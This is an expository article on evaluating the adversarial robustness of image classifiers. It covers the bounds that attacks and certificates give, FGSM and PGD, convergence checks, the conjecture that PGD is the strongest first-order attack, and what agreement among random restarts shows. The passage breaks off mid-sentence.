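# First-order adversaries and what gradients can show about worst-case robustness

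## The worst-case loss and the two sides from which it can be bounded

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Mądry and Kolter's conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* gives the standard illustration. A neural network labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. An algorithm then uses the network to compute a noise pattern, which is multiplied by 0.005 and added to the photograph. The change is too faint for a person to notice, but the same network now labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence.

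The worst-case loss measures how badly such a network can do under any alteration of that size, including those nobody has tried. Evaluators mostly estimate it with algorithms that use gradients to increase the loss, and these estimates can be too low but never too high.

### Loss, gradient and perturbation set

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the true label y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

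Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. These slopes, one per pixel, form the gradient with respect to the input, and moving the pixels along it raises the loss. Mądry and Kolter present the training and attack gradients as the same calculation, done with respect to different variables.

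An attacker with no limits could replace the input with a picture of an airliner, so an evaluation has to fix a perturbation set S, the set of changes δ that the adversary may make. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which lets the adversary change all the pixels at once, each by at most ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also requires the result to be a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Other choices include small rotations and shifts. Every number in a robustness evaluation holds only for the chosen set, so a network with a proved guarantee for the ℓ∞ ball may still fail on a rotated photograph.

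With S fixed, the worst-case loss at the input x is

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls this the inner maximization problem because it sits inside a second problem, choosing weights that make the average worst-case loss small. An evaluator is given the weights and faces only the inner problem, which is still hard because a neural network's loss is not concave in δ and can have many local maxima of different heights. Exact methods exist for networks built from ReLUs (units that compute max(z, 0)), the most studied kind in this literature. However, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

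### Bounds from below and from above

An attack is any procedure that searches S for a δ with high loss. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes steps up the gradient and projects back onto S after each one. If an attack finds a point δ′ in S, the worst-case loss is at least L(x + δ′, y), because the worst-case loss is the maximum over S. This holds whether δ′ was found by a gradient method, by blind guessing or by hand. A better attack can raise this lower bound, but failing to find a higher loss does not establish an upper bound.

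*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to running such evaluations, calls robustness a "negative goal" because one has to show that no attack succeeds. One successful attack therefore disproves robustness, but the question remains open even after a thousand attacks fail.

The upper bound has to come from somewhere else. A certificate is a number U together with a proof that L(x + δ, y) ≤ U for every δ in S, including all the points that no one has visited. Programs called verifiers produce such proofs, typically by reasoning about a simpler region that encloses everything the network could output. De Palma sets the two kinds of bound on either side of the unknown quantity:

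L(x + δ′, y) ≤ max L(x + δ, y) ≤ U.

The gap is the difference between the lowest proven upper bound U and the highest loss that any attack has found. If an attack reaches a loss of 0.9 and a verifier proves an upper bound of 3.2, the two results together place the maximum between 0.9 and 3.2, but not at any particular point in that range. The attack may have stopped at a low local maximum, the bound may be loose, or both. If a later attack reaches 3.1, the bound of 3.2 was nearly tight, whereas if a better verifier proves a bound of 0.95, the original attack had already come close to the maximum.

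Evaluations usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that no allowed perturbation causes the model to misclassify, or its complement, adversarial error, rather than the loss on a single input. (Tjeng and colleagues call robust accuracy "adversarial accuracy.") The same two tools bound these shares, but a lower bound on error is an upper bound on accuracy, and vice versa, which causes much confusion in practice.

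| Quantity | What an attack gives | What a certificate gives |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss at one input | lower bound | upper bound |
| Adversarial error on a test set | lower bound | upper bound |
| Robust accuracy on a test set | upper bound | lower bound |

So accuracy under attack overestimates the model's true robust accuracy and certified accuracy underestimates it, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also observes. The gap between them consists of inputs that no attack has broken and no verifier has certified. We don't know whether the model is robust on these inputs, and the lack of a certificate is not evidence that it isn't. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a verifier with loose bounds will count robust inputs as non-robust, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model.

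A white-box attack, one with full knowledge of the model, gives an upper bound on true worst-case robustness, so calling its result a "lower bound on robustness" needs justification. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains how the phrase can be correct. The result is a conservative lower bound on robustness to weaker adversaries, who cannot see gradients and should do no better. This assumes that the white-box attack was a good one.

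Evaluators who run several attacks can also report a weaker lower bound than their results support. They often compute an error rate for each attack and report the highest. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each input first and then averaging over inputs. If ten attacks each break a different tenth of the test set, the highest single error rate is 10%, but the adversarial error is 100% because every input is broken by at least one attack.

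Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, give an early example of both bounds on one model. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a method meant to make it easy to certify. At ε = 0.1, PGD produced errors on 4.11% of the test images, and their verifier certified all but 5.82%, so the adversarial error was between those two figures. Tjeng and colleagues later found that it was 4.38% by running a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, returns either an adversarial input or a certificate for every query. (The two papers differ slightly on the network's ordinary test error, 1.80% against 1.89%, but list the same two bounds.) Per 10,000 images, PGD had missed 27 that an adversary could flip, and the earlier verifier had failed to certify 144 that were safe. The attack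 gave much the closer bound here, but this could not be known from the first two figures alone.

How much the gap matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Wong and Kolter also tested a network with the same architecture and ordinary training. PGD found adversarial examples for 81.68% of the images and the verifier could certify none, which leaves 18 percentage points undecided. The lower bound alone is enough to show that this model is not robust, so the gap hardly matters. Their robustly trained network for recognising human activities from a small dataset had a worst-case error between 21.52% and 21.90% at ε = 0.05, so a complete verifier would add little. The difficult cases are models that resist attack on most images but can be certified on far fewer.

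### High loss and a wrong prediction

In practice, an evaluator often needs to know only whether some allowed perturbation flips the prediction, not the maximum loss. The value of the loss only partly indicates whether such a perturbation exists.

When a classifier errs, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true one. The true class then has probability at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.693. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) derive this threshold in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, counting ties as errors. If a certificate proves that the cross-entropy stays below ln 2 over the whole perturbation set, the prediction is correct everywhere in the set. A proved upper bound of 0.6 establishes this as well as a bound of 0.2 does, so an evaluator who has either can stop, however large the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Mądry and colleagues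 argue that a small worst-case loss guarantees robustness against every allowed attack, and a loss below ln 2 is small enough to guarantee correct predictions.

A high loss does not always mean that the model has misclassified the input. Le and colleagues show that with K classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of up to ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. An attack that raises the loss to 2.2 on a ten-class problem may only have made the model very unsure, so one has to check the predicted class to know whether the attack caused an error.

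An attack could even solve the inner maximization problem perfectly and still miss an adversarial example. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) construct such a case in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. With illustrative numbers, a ten-class problem might have a perturbation set of two points. At the first, the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09, and the other eight have 0.10 each. The prediction is barely correct, and the loss is 2.21. At the second, the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the first point, so the evaluation counts the model as robust on this input.

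Instead of the loss, Robey and colleagues propose to maximize the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, once for each wrong class. If the largest of these maxima is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example; otherwise, ties aside, none exists. The maximum therefore determines whether an adversarial example exists, but the search for it can still get stuck, as it can when maximizing the loss.

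Verifiers generally work with margins already. For each wrong class k, they compute a number m_k that the true class's lead over k provably never falls below, and if all the m_k are positive the input has its certificate. Putting the same numbers into the cross-entropy formula gives an upper bound on the loss,

U = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)), summed over the wrong classes.

With ten classes and a proved lead of 1 over each rival, U is 1.46, well above ln 2, but the prediction cannot change. The ln 2 test is sufficient but not necessary, so it is better to check margin bounds when they are available.

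The distinction also affects comparisons between models, because worst-case loss is a poor way to rank them by robustness. Le and colleagues prove that a model with no adversarial error can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than a model whose adversarial error is close to 100%. The proof relies on specially constructed models, but they also found pairs of trained image classifiers for which their attack-based estimates of the two measures gave opposite rankings.

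### A running example

Real networks have thousands of input dimensions, and nobody can draw their loss. A loss on a single number δ between −1 and 1 is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

L(δ) = 1 + 0.5|δ − 0.1| + 5000[ReLU(δ − 0.099) − 2ReLU(δ − 0.1) + ReLU(δ − 0.101)].

The absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(δ − 0.1) + ReLU(0.1 − δ), and one of these already appears in the bracket. The whole function is therefore a neural network with four ReLUs in one hidden layer. The perturbation set is the interval [−1, 1], the one-dimensional ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. Failure here means that L exceeds 2.5, so the loss alone determines whether a perturbation causes failure, and the complications of cross-entropy do not arise.

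The loss falls in a straight line from 1.55 at the left end to almost 1 at δ = 0.099. It then rises sharply to 6 at δ = 0.1, drops back to near 1 by δ = 0.101, and climbs gently to 1.45 at the right end. The spike is 0.002 wide at its base, so it would fill one column of pixels on a plot 1,000 pixels across.

Nothing suggests that trained networks commonly look like this, and the slopes on the spike are unrealistically steep. The example is still fair, because Mądry and colleagues concede that their experiments with PGD do not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values, such as this spike.

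Removing the spike from L gives L₀(δ) = 1 + 0.5|δ − 0.1|. The maximum of L₀ is 1.55, at δ = −1, so L₀ never fails. L and L₀ differ only between δ = 0.099 and δ = 0.101. If an attack returns 1.55, that value is the exact maximum of L₀ but only about a quarter of the maximum of L.

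## Running an attack that uses only gradients

Whether an attack can find the spike in L depends on what information it uses to search. Mądry and colleagues call an attack first-order if it uses only the loss and its gradient at the points it visits. The term "first-order" refers to the gradient, which is the first derivative of the loss.

A zero-order attack has less to work with. It submits inputs to the model and sees the loss, or in some cases only the predicted label. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, list several attacks of this kind, some of which estimate the gradient from loss values. A second-order attack also uses curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes from point to point. An attack can also reason over the weights themselves. On the running example, the four kinds of attack learn different things at δ = 0:

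| Attack | What it uses | What it learns at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | loss values or labels | the loss is 1.05 |
| First-order | loss values and gradients | the slope is also known: −0.5 |
| Second-order | curvature as well | the curvature is also known: 0 |
| Over the weights | the network's parameters | the slope changes only at 0.099, 0.1 and 0.101 |

Curvature doesn't help find the maximum here because L is piecewise linear. Such a function reaches its maximum at a kink or an endpoint of the interval, so anyone who can read the weights can evaluate L at five points and work out that its maximum is 6.

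Image networks have far too many linear pieces to list, but an attack can still benefit from knowing the weights. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formula for the exact linear function that a ReLU network computes on the piece around a given input. A first-order attack can work out the same function from the output and gradient at that input, but the weights can also be used to compute where the piece ends. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018), Croce and Hein built an attack that optimizes over these pieces directly. The complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues searches them exhaustively, given enough time.

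"First-order" restricts how an attacker uses a model, not how much access the attacker has. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute a gradient, needs the weights, so most first-order attacks are white-box attacks, but they use the weights only to compute gradients. A model that resists every first-order attack may still fail against an attacker who has the same weights and also uses them in other ways.

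### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest first-order attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient g at the original input and sets

δ = ε sign(g),

so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible perturbation. Pixel i would add δᵢgᵢ to the loss, which is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The total rise would be ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Many tiny contributions can add up to a large rise, and Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why faint changes fool a network with many inputs.

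FGSM finds the most damaging allowed perturbation for logistic regression, a classifier that passes a single linear function of the pixels through a fixed curve. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A neural network is only approximately linear in the pixels, so FGSM may find a perturbation that is much less damaging than the worst one.

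### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. For an ℓ∞ ball, one run works as follows:

1. Draw a random δ from the perturbation set S.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project the result back onto S. For the ball, this means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. If S requires a valid image, clip the pixel values too.
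5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and keep the point with the highest loss.

(The name says "descent" because the same procedure lowers the negative of the loss.)

The sign in step 3 has the same justification as in FGSM. If the loss is locally linear, the signed step increases it the most among all steps that change no pixel by more than α. Mądry and colleagues chose it because it makes the step size easier to set. In the running example, an attack that multiplied the raw slope by 0.02 would take steps of 0.01 on the gentle parts of L and a step of about 100 on the spike.

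Taking the sign of each slope discards its size, and Yang and colleagues measured how this affects an attack. They attacked a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions. After one step, raw gradients gave the stronger attack, leaving 58.74% accuracy against 65.51% for sign steps. After seven steps, sign steps gave the stronger attack, leaving 43.19% accuracy against 44.54% for raw gradients. By then, sign steps had moved 87% of the pixels to the edge of their allowed range, compared with 59% for raw gradients.

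Yang and colleagues attributed the problem partly to clipping, which erases differences in size when pixels reach the edge. When they kept an unclipped copy of δ and clipped it only to evaluate the loss, raw gradients reduced accuracy to 42.88%, slightly lower than sign steps did. So the sign step is convenient for the ℓ∞ ball but not necessary.

An evaluator has to choose the step size and the number of steps together, because their product limits how far the attack can move each pixel. A pixel that starts at −ε and should end at +ε has to move 2ε. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, point out that 12 steps of ε/6 are enough. The main MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4 in a range 0.6 wide. Even if no gradient ever changed sign, a third of the randomly placed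 pixels would stop short of the edge of that range (ignoring the limits on valid pixel values). With 100 steps, accuracy under attack fell from 93.2% to 91.8%, and the extra distance may account for some of that drop.

Some images need far more steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that an undefended network for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, typically failed after three steps, but some images on defended networks took thousands. The paper repeats an older recommendation to run at least 1,000. Most of these steps achieve nothing on an image that PGD cannot break, because the attack often ends up cycling through the same few points on the boundary of the ball. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path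 forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the run at the first repeat, which gives the same result as the full run with up to 96% less computation.

The fixed step size causes such cycles. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

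With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. The average advantage was small. Auto-PGD left 54.00% accuracy, while the fixed-step version that most often did best left 54.84%. Doldo and colleagues dispute even this advantage. They found that Auto-PGD often performs about as well as fixed-step PGD or worse. An evaluator who has the compute for both attacks may as well run both.

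The random start makes it worth running the attack more than once, because different starts can lead to different local maxima. Without it, PGD starts from the original input and follows the same path every time. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under a single run of 40-step PGD. With 20 restarts, the 40-step attack lowered accuracy to 90.4%, and a 100-step attack lowered it to 89.3%.

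### PGD on the running example

PGD maximizes L on the interval from −1 to 1 with steps of 0.01. Each run continues until the point stops moving, which takes at most about 110 steps. In one dimension, the sign of the gradient gives the uphill direction.

If the run starts to the left of 0.099, the loss rises towards the left, so the run moves to δ = −1 and ends with a loss of 1.55. If it starts to the right of 0.101, it moves to δ = +1 and ends with a loss of 1.45. A run that starts on the rising side of the spike, between 0.099 and 0.1, moves towards the peak, but its step of 0.01 carries it past the spike, which is only 0.002 wide, and it continues to +1. A run that starts on the falling side jumps over the peak to the left and ends at −1.

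Of the starts, 55% end at −1, 45% end at +1, and none end on the spike. If the program keeps the best point of each run, it will detect a failure when the start itself has a loss above 2.5. That happens for 0.07% of starts, and the gradient does not help find them.

Smaller steps help very little. With a step size just under 0.001, a run that starts on the spike stays there, but 99.9% of runs start outside the spike and still move away from it. At that step size, the longest runs would need more than 1,100 steps to reach an end of the interval.

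### Telling whether the attack has converged

An evaluator would like to know whether PGD has finished climbing or has merely run out of steps. The size of the gradient does not settle this. At δ = −1 the slope of L is still −0.5, and only the edge of the perturbation set stops the run. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how much the loss could still rise within S if it continued in a straight line from the current point. They call this quantity the first-order stationary condition:

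c(δ) = max ⟨δ′ − δ, ∇L⟩ over all δ′ in S,

where ∇L is the gradient at the current point and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. For the ℓ∞ ball, the best δ′ is the one FGSM would choose, ε sign(∇L). Substituting it gives

c(δ) = ε‖∇L‖₁ − ⟨δ, ∇L⟩.

The value is never negative. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel with a non-zero slope has reached the edge its slope points towards. For example, at the end of the interval, δ = −1, ε = 1 and the slope is −0.5, so c is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

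The short formula assumes that S is the plain ball. If S also requires valid pixel values, a black pixel cannot get any darker, but the formula still counts the loss gained by darkening it. The definition still gives the right value, which is the sum of the largest increases in loss that each pixel can produce within its own limits.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure c on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They sorted the results of a ten-step PGD attack into 20 groups by their value of c, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower values of c had higher average loss and lower accuracy. For 20 individual images, c fell steadily towards zero as PGD ran, while the loss levelled off at very different values depending on the image. This makes c a better guide than the loss to whether a run is complete.

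If c stays above zero after many steps, that is a warning that the loss may be rugged. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) works through the one-dimensional case. If the steps are long enough in total to reach the edge and c is still positive, they cannot all have pointed the same way. c also never reaches zero in a run caught in a cycle, because PGD does not move away from a point where c is zero.

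For a concave loss, but not in general, c bounds how far the attack's loss falls below the maximum. A concave loss lies on or below its tangent at every point, so no δ′ in S can have a loss above L(δ) + c(δ), and c(δ) = 0 proves that the attack has found the maximum.

The running example shows how badly this fails for other functions. At δ = −1, L(δ) + c(δ) is 1.55, but the maximum loss is 6. c is also zero at δ = +1, where the loss is only 1.45, so it does not distinguish the better endpoint from the worse one. Next to the true maximum, c is between about 4,500 and 5,500, because it extends the steep sides of the spike in a straight line across the interval. At the peak, the gradient does not exist. So a value of zero shows that a run has converged, but a large value may mean either that the run is unfinished or that it is beside a kink.

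### What theorems guarantee about PGD

For some small networks there are proofs that gradient attacks succeed, though they differ in what they count as success.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step very probably flips the sign of the output of a two-layer network with random weights. The step is short, roughly 1/√d of the length of an input with d dimensions. Over that distance the network is almost linear and its slope is not small, so the step changes the output enough to flip its sign. For ReLU networks, the proof requires a width somewhat greater than d but not exponential in d. The step finds an adversarial example but is not proven to maximize the loss. Bubeck and colleagues also say that theory does not yet explain why adversarially trained networks can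 resist one step but fail against several steps.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020) prove in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that PGD with raw gradients gets close to a local maximum of the squared-error loss. Their network has two layers, random weights and softplus units, which compute the smooth function ln(1 + eᶻ). The perturbation δ is confined to a small ℓ2 ball, which limits its Euclidean length. They also assume that the prediction error stays away from zero throughout the ball.

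Under these conditions, PGD with a small step size η comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum after about 1/η² steps, with high probability. The gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so the attack reaches the surface, which has no saddle points where it could get stuck.

The theorem requires a very wide network, in which the number of hidden units grows at least as fast as d to the power 5/2. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, that is about 17 million units, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem also assumes random weights, as in a network before training, whereas evaluators usually test trained networks. Even where the theorem applies, the local maximum need not be the global one.

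*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) does not require very wide networks or random hidden weights. It considers two-class networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, units that compute max(au, u) for some a between 0 and 1. All output weights have the same magnitude, and the perturbation set is again an ℓ2 ball. PGD maximizes a modified loss, −ln(1 + eᶻ), instead of the usual cross-entropy, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the network's score in favour of the true class.

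The theorem assumes that an effective attack exists, meaning a point in S that the network misclassifies by a sufficient margin. Suppose the wrong class has probability p at that point. If the step size η is below a limit set by the weights, then after T steps PGD has found a point where the wrong class has probability at least

p/2 − 2ε²/(ηT).

Since p is less than 1, this lower bound is below one half, so the theorem does not guarantee that PGD will flip the prediction.

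The contrapositive is more useful to an evaluator. A misclassified point has p above one half. So if the assumptions on the network hold, and a long run never raises the probability of the wrong class to nearly a quarter, no effective attack exists. A failed run can establish this because the theorem combines its result with facts about the weights. Adversarial examples with a smaller margin may still exist.

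### The conjecture that PGD is as good as any first-order attack

Going well beyond these theorems, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attack which uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better local maxima than PGD does. If they are right, a network that resists PGD resists first-order attacks in general. They base this on experiments in which up to 100,000 restarts per image reached similar losses, and networks trained against PGD also withstood other attacks. On their MNIST network, a 40-step attack with a different loss function was weaker than ordinary PGD, leaving 94.0% accuracy rather than 93.2%.

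The conjecture doesn't specify how large an improvement counts as "much better", or which version of PGD is the baseline. Using more steps and restarts alone lowered accuracy on that same network from 93.2% to 89.3%. Still, the results of later first-order attacks fit the conjecture fairly well. Yang and colleagues compared their raw-gradient method with PGD in 19 settings, at seven steps each, and it never lowered accuracy by over 1.2 percentage points more than PGD did. The average gain from Auto-PGD was also under one percentage point. These comparisons mostly concern networks with useful gradients, and they cannot rule out a better first-order attack that nobody has tried.

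Attacks that use the weights have beaten PGD by more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, compute bounds on the network's output over a whole region around the current point. They use the slope of these bounds to choose where PGD should start. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, this interval attack raised the success rate from 39.2% to 56.2%, from 34.4% to 44.4%, and from 7.2% to 11.6%. The last network was the public model of Mądry and colleagues. (The paper reports an average relative gain of 47%, but for the second network it seems to have used the gain over another attack. Against PGD the average is nearer 45%.)

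Wang, Chen and colleagues also chose two images that the interval attack could break and PGD could not. On these images, PGD failed from all 100,000 random starts, while the interval attack succeeded from more than half of its 100,000. They conclude that PGD is not the ultimate first-order adversary, but that depends on what counts as first-order. The interval attack computes its bounds by passing whole ranges of inputs through the layers, which requires the weights and not just gradients at visited points. It is therefore not first-order by the definition used here, and its success does not refute the conjecture. Even so, a model that withstands PGD may still be broken by an attacker who has its weights.

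Other attacks built for ReLU networks also suggest that PGD can overestimate robustness. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) searched over the network's linear pieces and found robust accuracy similar to or significantly lower than PGD's. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that its attack significantly outperforms PGD on robust models, even when PGD runs for enough steps to converge.

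Mądry and colleagues compare their first-order adversary to the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography. Cryptographers usually require a scheme to withstand only attack algorithms whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. They state a hardness assumption, for instance that no such algorithm can factor large numbers, and prove by reduction that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve the hard problem.

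Like the conjecture about PGD, the hardness assumption is unproved, and people believe it largely because decades of attempts to refute it have failed. But the assumption concerns one precisely stated problem, and a proof connects it to the security of the scheme. The conjecture about PGD covers every network that anyone might train, and no reduction shows that a better first-order attack would solve a problem believed to be hard. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity of many machine-learning problems is poorly understood, so they limit the adversary's optimization method instead of its computing time.

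A first-order adversary is much weaker than the cryptographic one. Real attackers have limited computing time, but an attacker who has the weights can use more than gradients. On two of the three MNIST networks, Wang, Chen and colleagues gave PGD and the interval attack the same amount of time, and the interval attack still did better than PGD. Because it needed no extra time, a definition based on computing time would have included the interval attack.

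Another difference is that a cryptographer draws a key at random, without regard to any particular attack, whereas adversarial training selects weights on which PGD does badly. PGD can do badly either because there are no adversarial examples or because they are hard for it to find. Tjeng and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly and found that PGD's success rate drops sharply when that perturbation is only just within ε. They point out that someone could exploit this to train a network that looks robust under PGD but is not.

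## What agreement among PGD restarts shows

When evaluators run PGD from many random starts, the runs often end at nearly the same loss. That value may still be below the maximum, because every restart draws its starting point from the same distribution and follows the same update rule. If one run is unlikely to reach the maximum, each of the others is just as unlikely to reach it.

### The concentration experiment

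The best-known evidence that restarts agree comes from Mądry and colleagues, who based their conjecture about first-order attacks on it. They took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, drew 100,000 starting points uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball around each image, and ran PGD from each point until the loss levelled off. They did this for a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one, for a total of two million runs.

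On each image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. These losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. Plots of 20 runs per image show the loss rising similarly from every start and levelling off after a few steps.

The runs reached different points, however. Mądry and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of maxima and found it close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°, as they nearly always are between random directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image would have moved away from them.

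Some of the distance between maxima may come from pixels that don't affect the network's output. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network had become a set of threshold filters, which ignore any change to a sufficiently dark pixel. Such a pixel has a gradient of zero, so PGD leaves it at its random starting value. Two runs could therefore make the same effective change to the image and still end far apart. This is an inference from the weights, and it would apply only to networks that ignore many pixels.

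Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that "isolated maxima with much larger function value" may still exist, but they expect first-order methods to have trouble finding them, since 100,000 restarts found none.

The small number of images is a separate weakness. Suppose the five images from each dataset were a random sample. If 45% of the images in a dataset had widely scattered losses, the sample would still include none of them about 5% of the time. So concentrated losses on all five images can't rule out scattered losses on a large minority of the dataset, and more restarts per image would not help.

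### What N agreeing restarts establish

Suppose an evaluator has run N restarts on one image and then runs one more. The final losses are independent draws from the same distribution, so each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to reach the highest loss. The extra run therefore beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/(N + 1), or less if runs can tie. That is about 1% after 100 restarts and 0.001% after 100,000, whatever the distribution looks like.

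By the same argument, if no runs tie, the best of 2N runs is equally likely to be among the first N or the last N, so doubling the number of restarts has an even chance of raising the best loss. An evaluator who keeps doubling should expect the best loss to rise a little now and then.

The figure of 1/(N + 1) is an average over all the results that the N runs might have given. For an upper limit, let p be the chance that a single restart reaches a loss above m. The chance that N restarts all fail to do so is

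(1 − p)^N.

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger, the N restarts would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one success. So 3/N is a 95% upper limit on p: 3% after 100 restarts and 0.003% after 100,000. (The limit holds even though the evaluator took m from the runs themselves instead of fixing it beforehand.)

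Both results describe the sampler. They limit how often a restart does better than m, but not how much better it could do.

In the running example, PGD with steps of 0.01 jumps over the spike. With steps of 0.0001, a run that starts anywhere on the spike climbs to within 0.25 of its peak value of 6. But the spike is only 0.002 wide and the interval has length 2, so a random start lands on the spike with probability 0.001. One hundred restarts all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and even 3,000 restarts all miss it with probability 0.050.

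If 100 restarts miss the spike, about 55 of them end at a loss of 1.55 and the rest at 1.45. The evaluator can correctly report that a restart has at most a 3% chance of finding a higher loss, but the worst-case loss is 6. The same 100 runs on L₀, which has no spike, would give identical results.

In this example the chance of hitting the spike equals its share of the interval. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (Lagaris and Tsoulos, 2007) gives the general formula. If a basin fills a fraction π of the search region, at least one of K uniform starts falls in it with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. For any basin with non-zero volume, this probability tends to 1 as K grows, so enough restarts will find every maximum.

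In high dimensions, running enough restarts can be infeasible. On an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, a box-shaped basin that covers 90% of every pixel's allowed range fills only 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 1.3 × 10⁻³⁶, of the allowed volume. An evaluator would need about 2 × 10³⁶ restarts for a 95% chance of hitting it. The box would have to cover 99.1% of every pixel's range for each restart to have a 0.001 chance of hitting it, the same chance as for the spike.

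The calculation assumes that the basin is a box and that every pixel matters. Real basins can have other shapes, and following the gradient can bring a run in from far away. If only 20 pixels decided whether a run reached the maximum, a basin covering 90% of each pixel's range would give a random start a 12% chance of landing in it. The calculation shows that any feasible number of random starts can miss a basin that looks wide along every axis, but it doesn't show that trained networks have high maxima in tiny basins.

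### Estimating what the restarts have not seen

The points where PGD runs end provide information beyond their losses. If the runs keep returning to the same few maxima, they have probably explored most of the perturbation set, but if every run finds a new maximum, they have not.

The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next run will reach a new maximum. It is the number of maxima that exactly one run reached, divided by the total number of runs. The reasoning is that any run can be treated as if it came after all the others. It found a new maximum exactly when no other run reached the same one, and the share of runs for which this is true is the Good–Turing estimate.

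Researchers in global optimization faced the same problem with multistart methods, which launch a local search from each of many random points. Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods*, worked out when such a search should stop. They begin with a prior belief that treats every possible number of optima as equally likely and, for a given number, every division of the search region into basins as equally likely. Suppose N searches have found w different optima. Boender and Rinnooy Kan then derive

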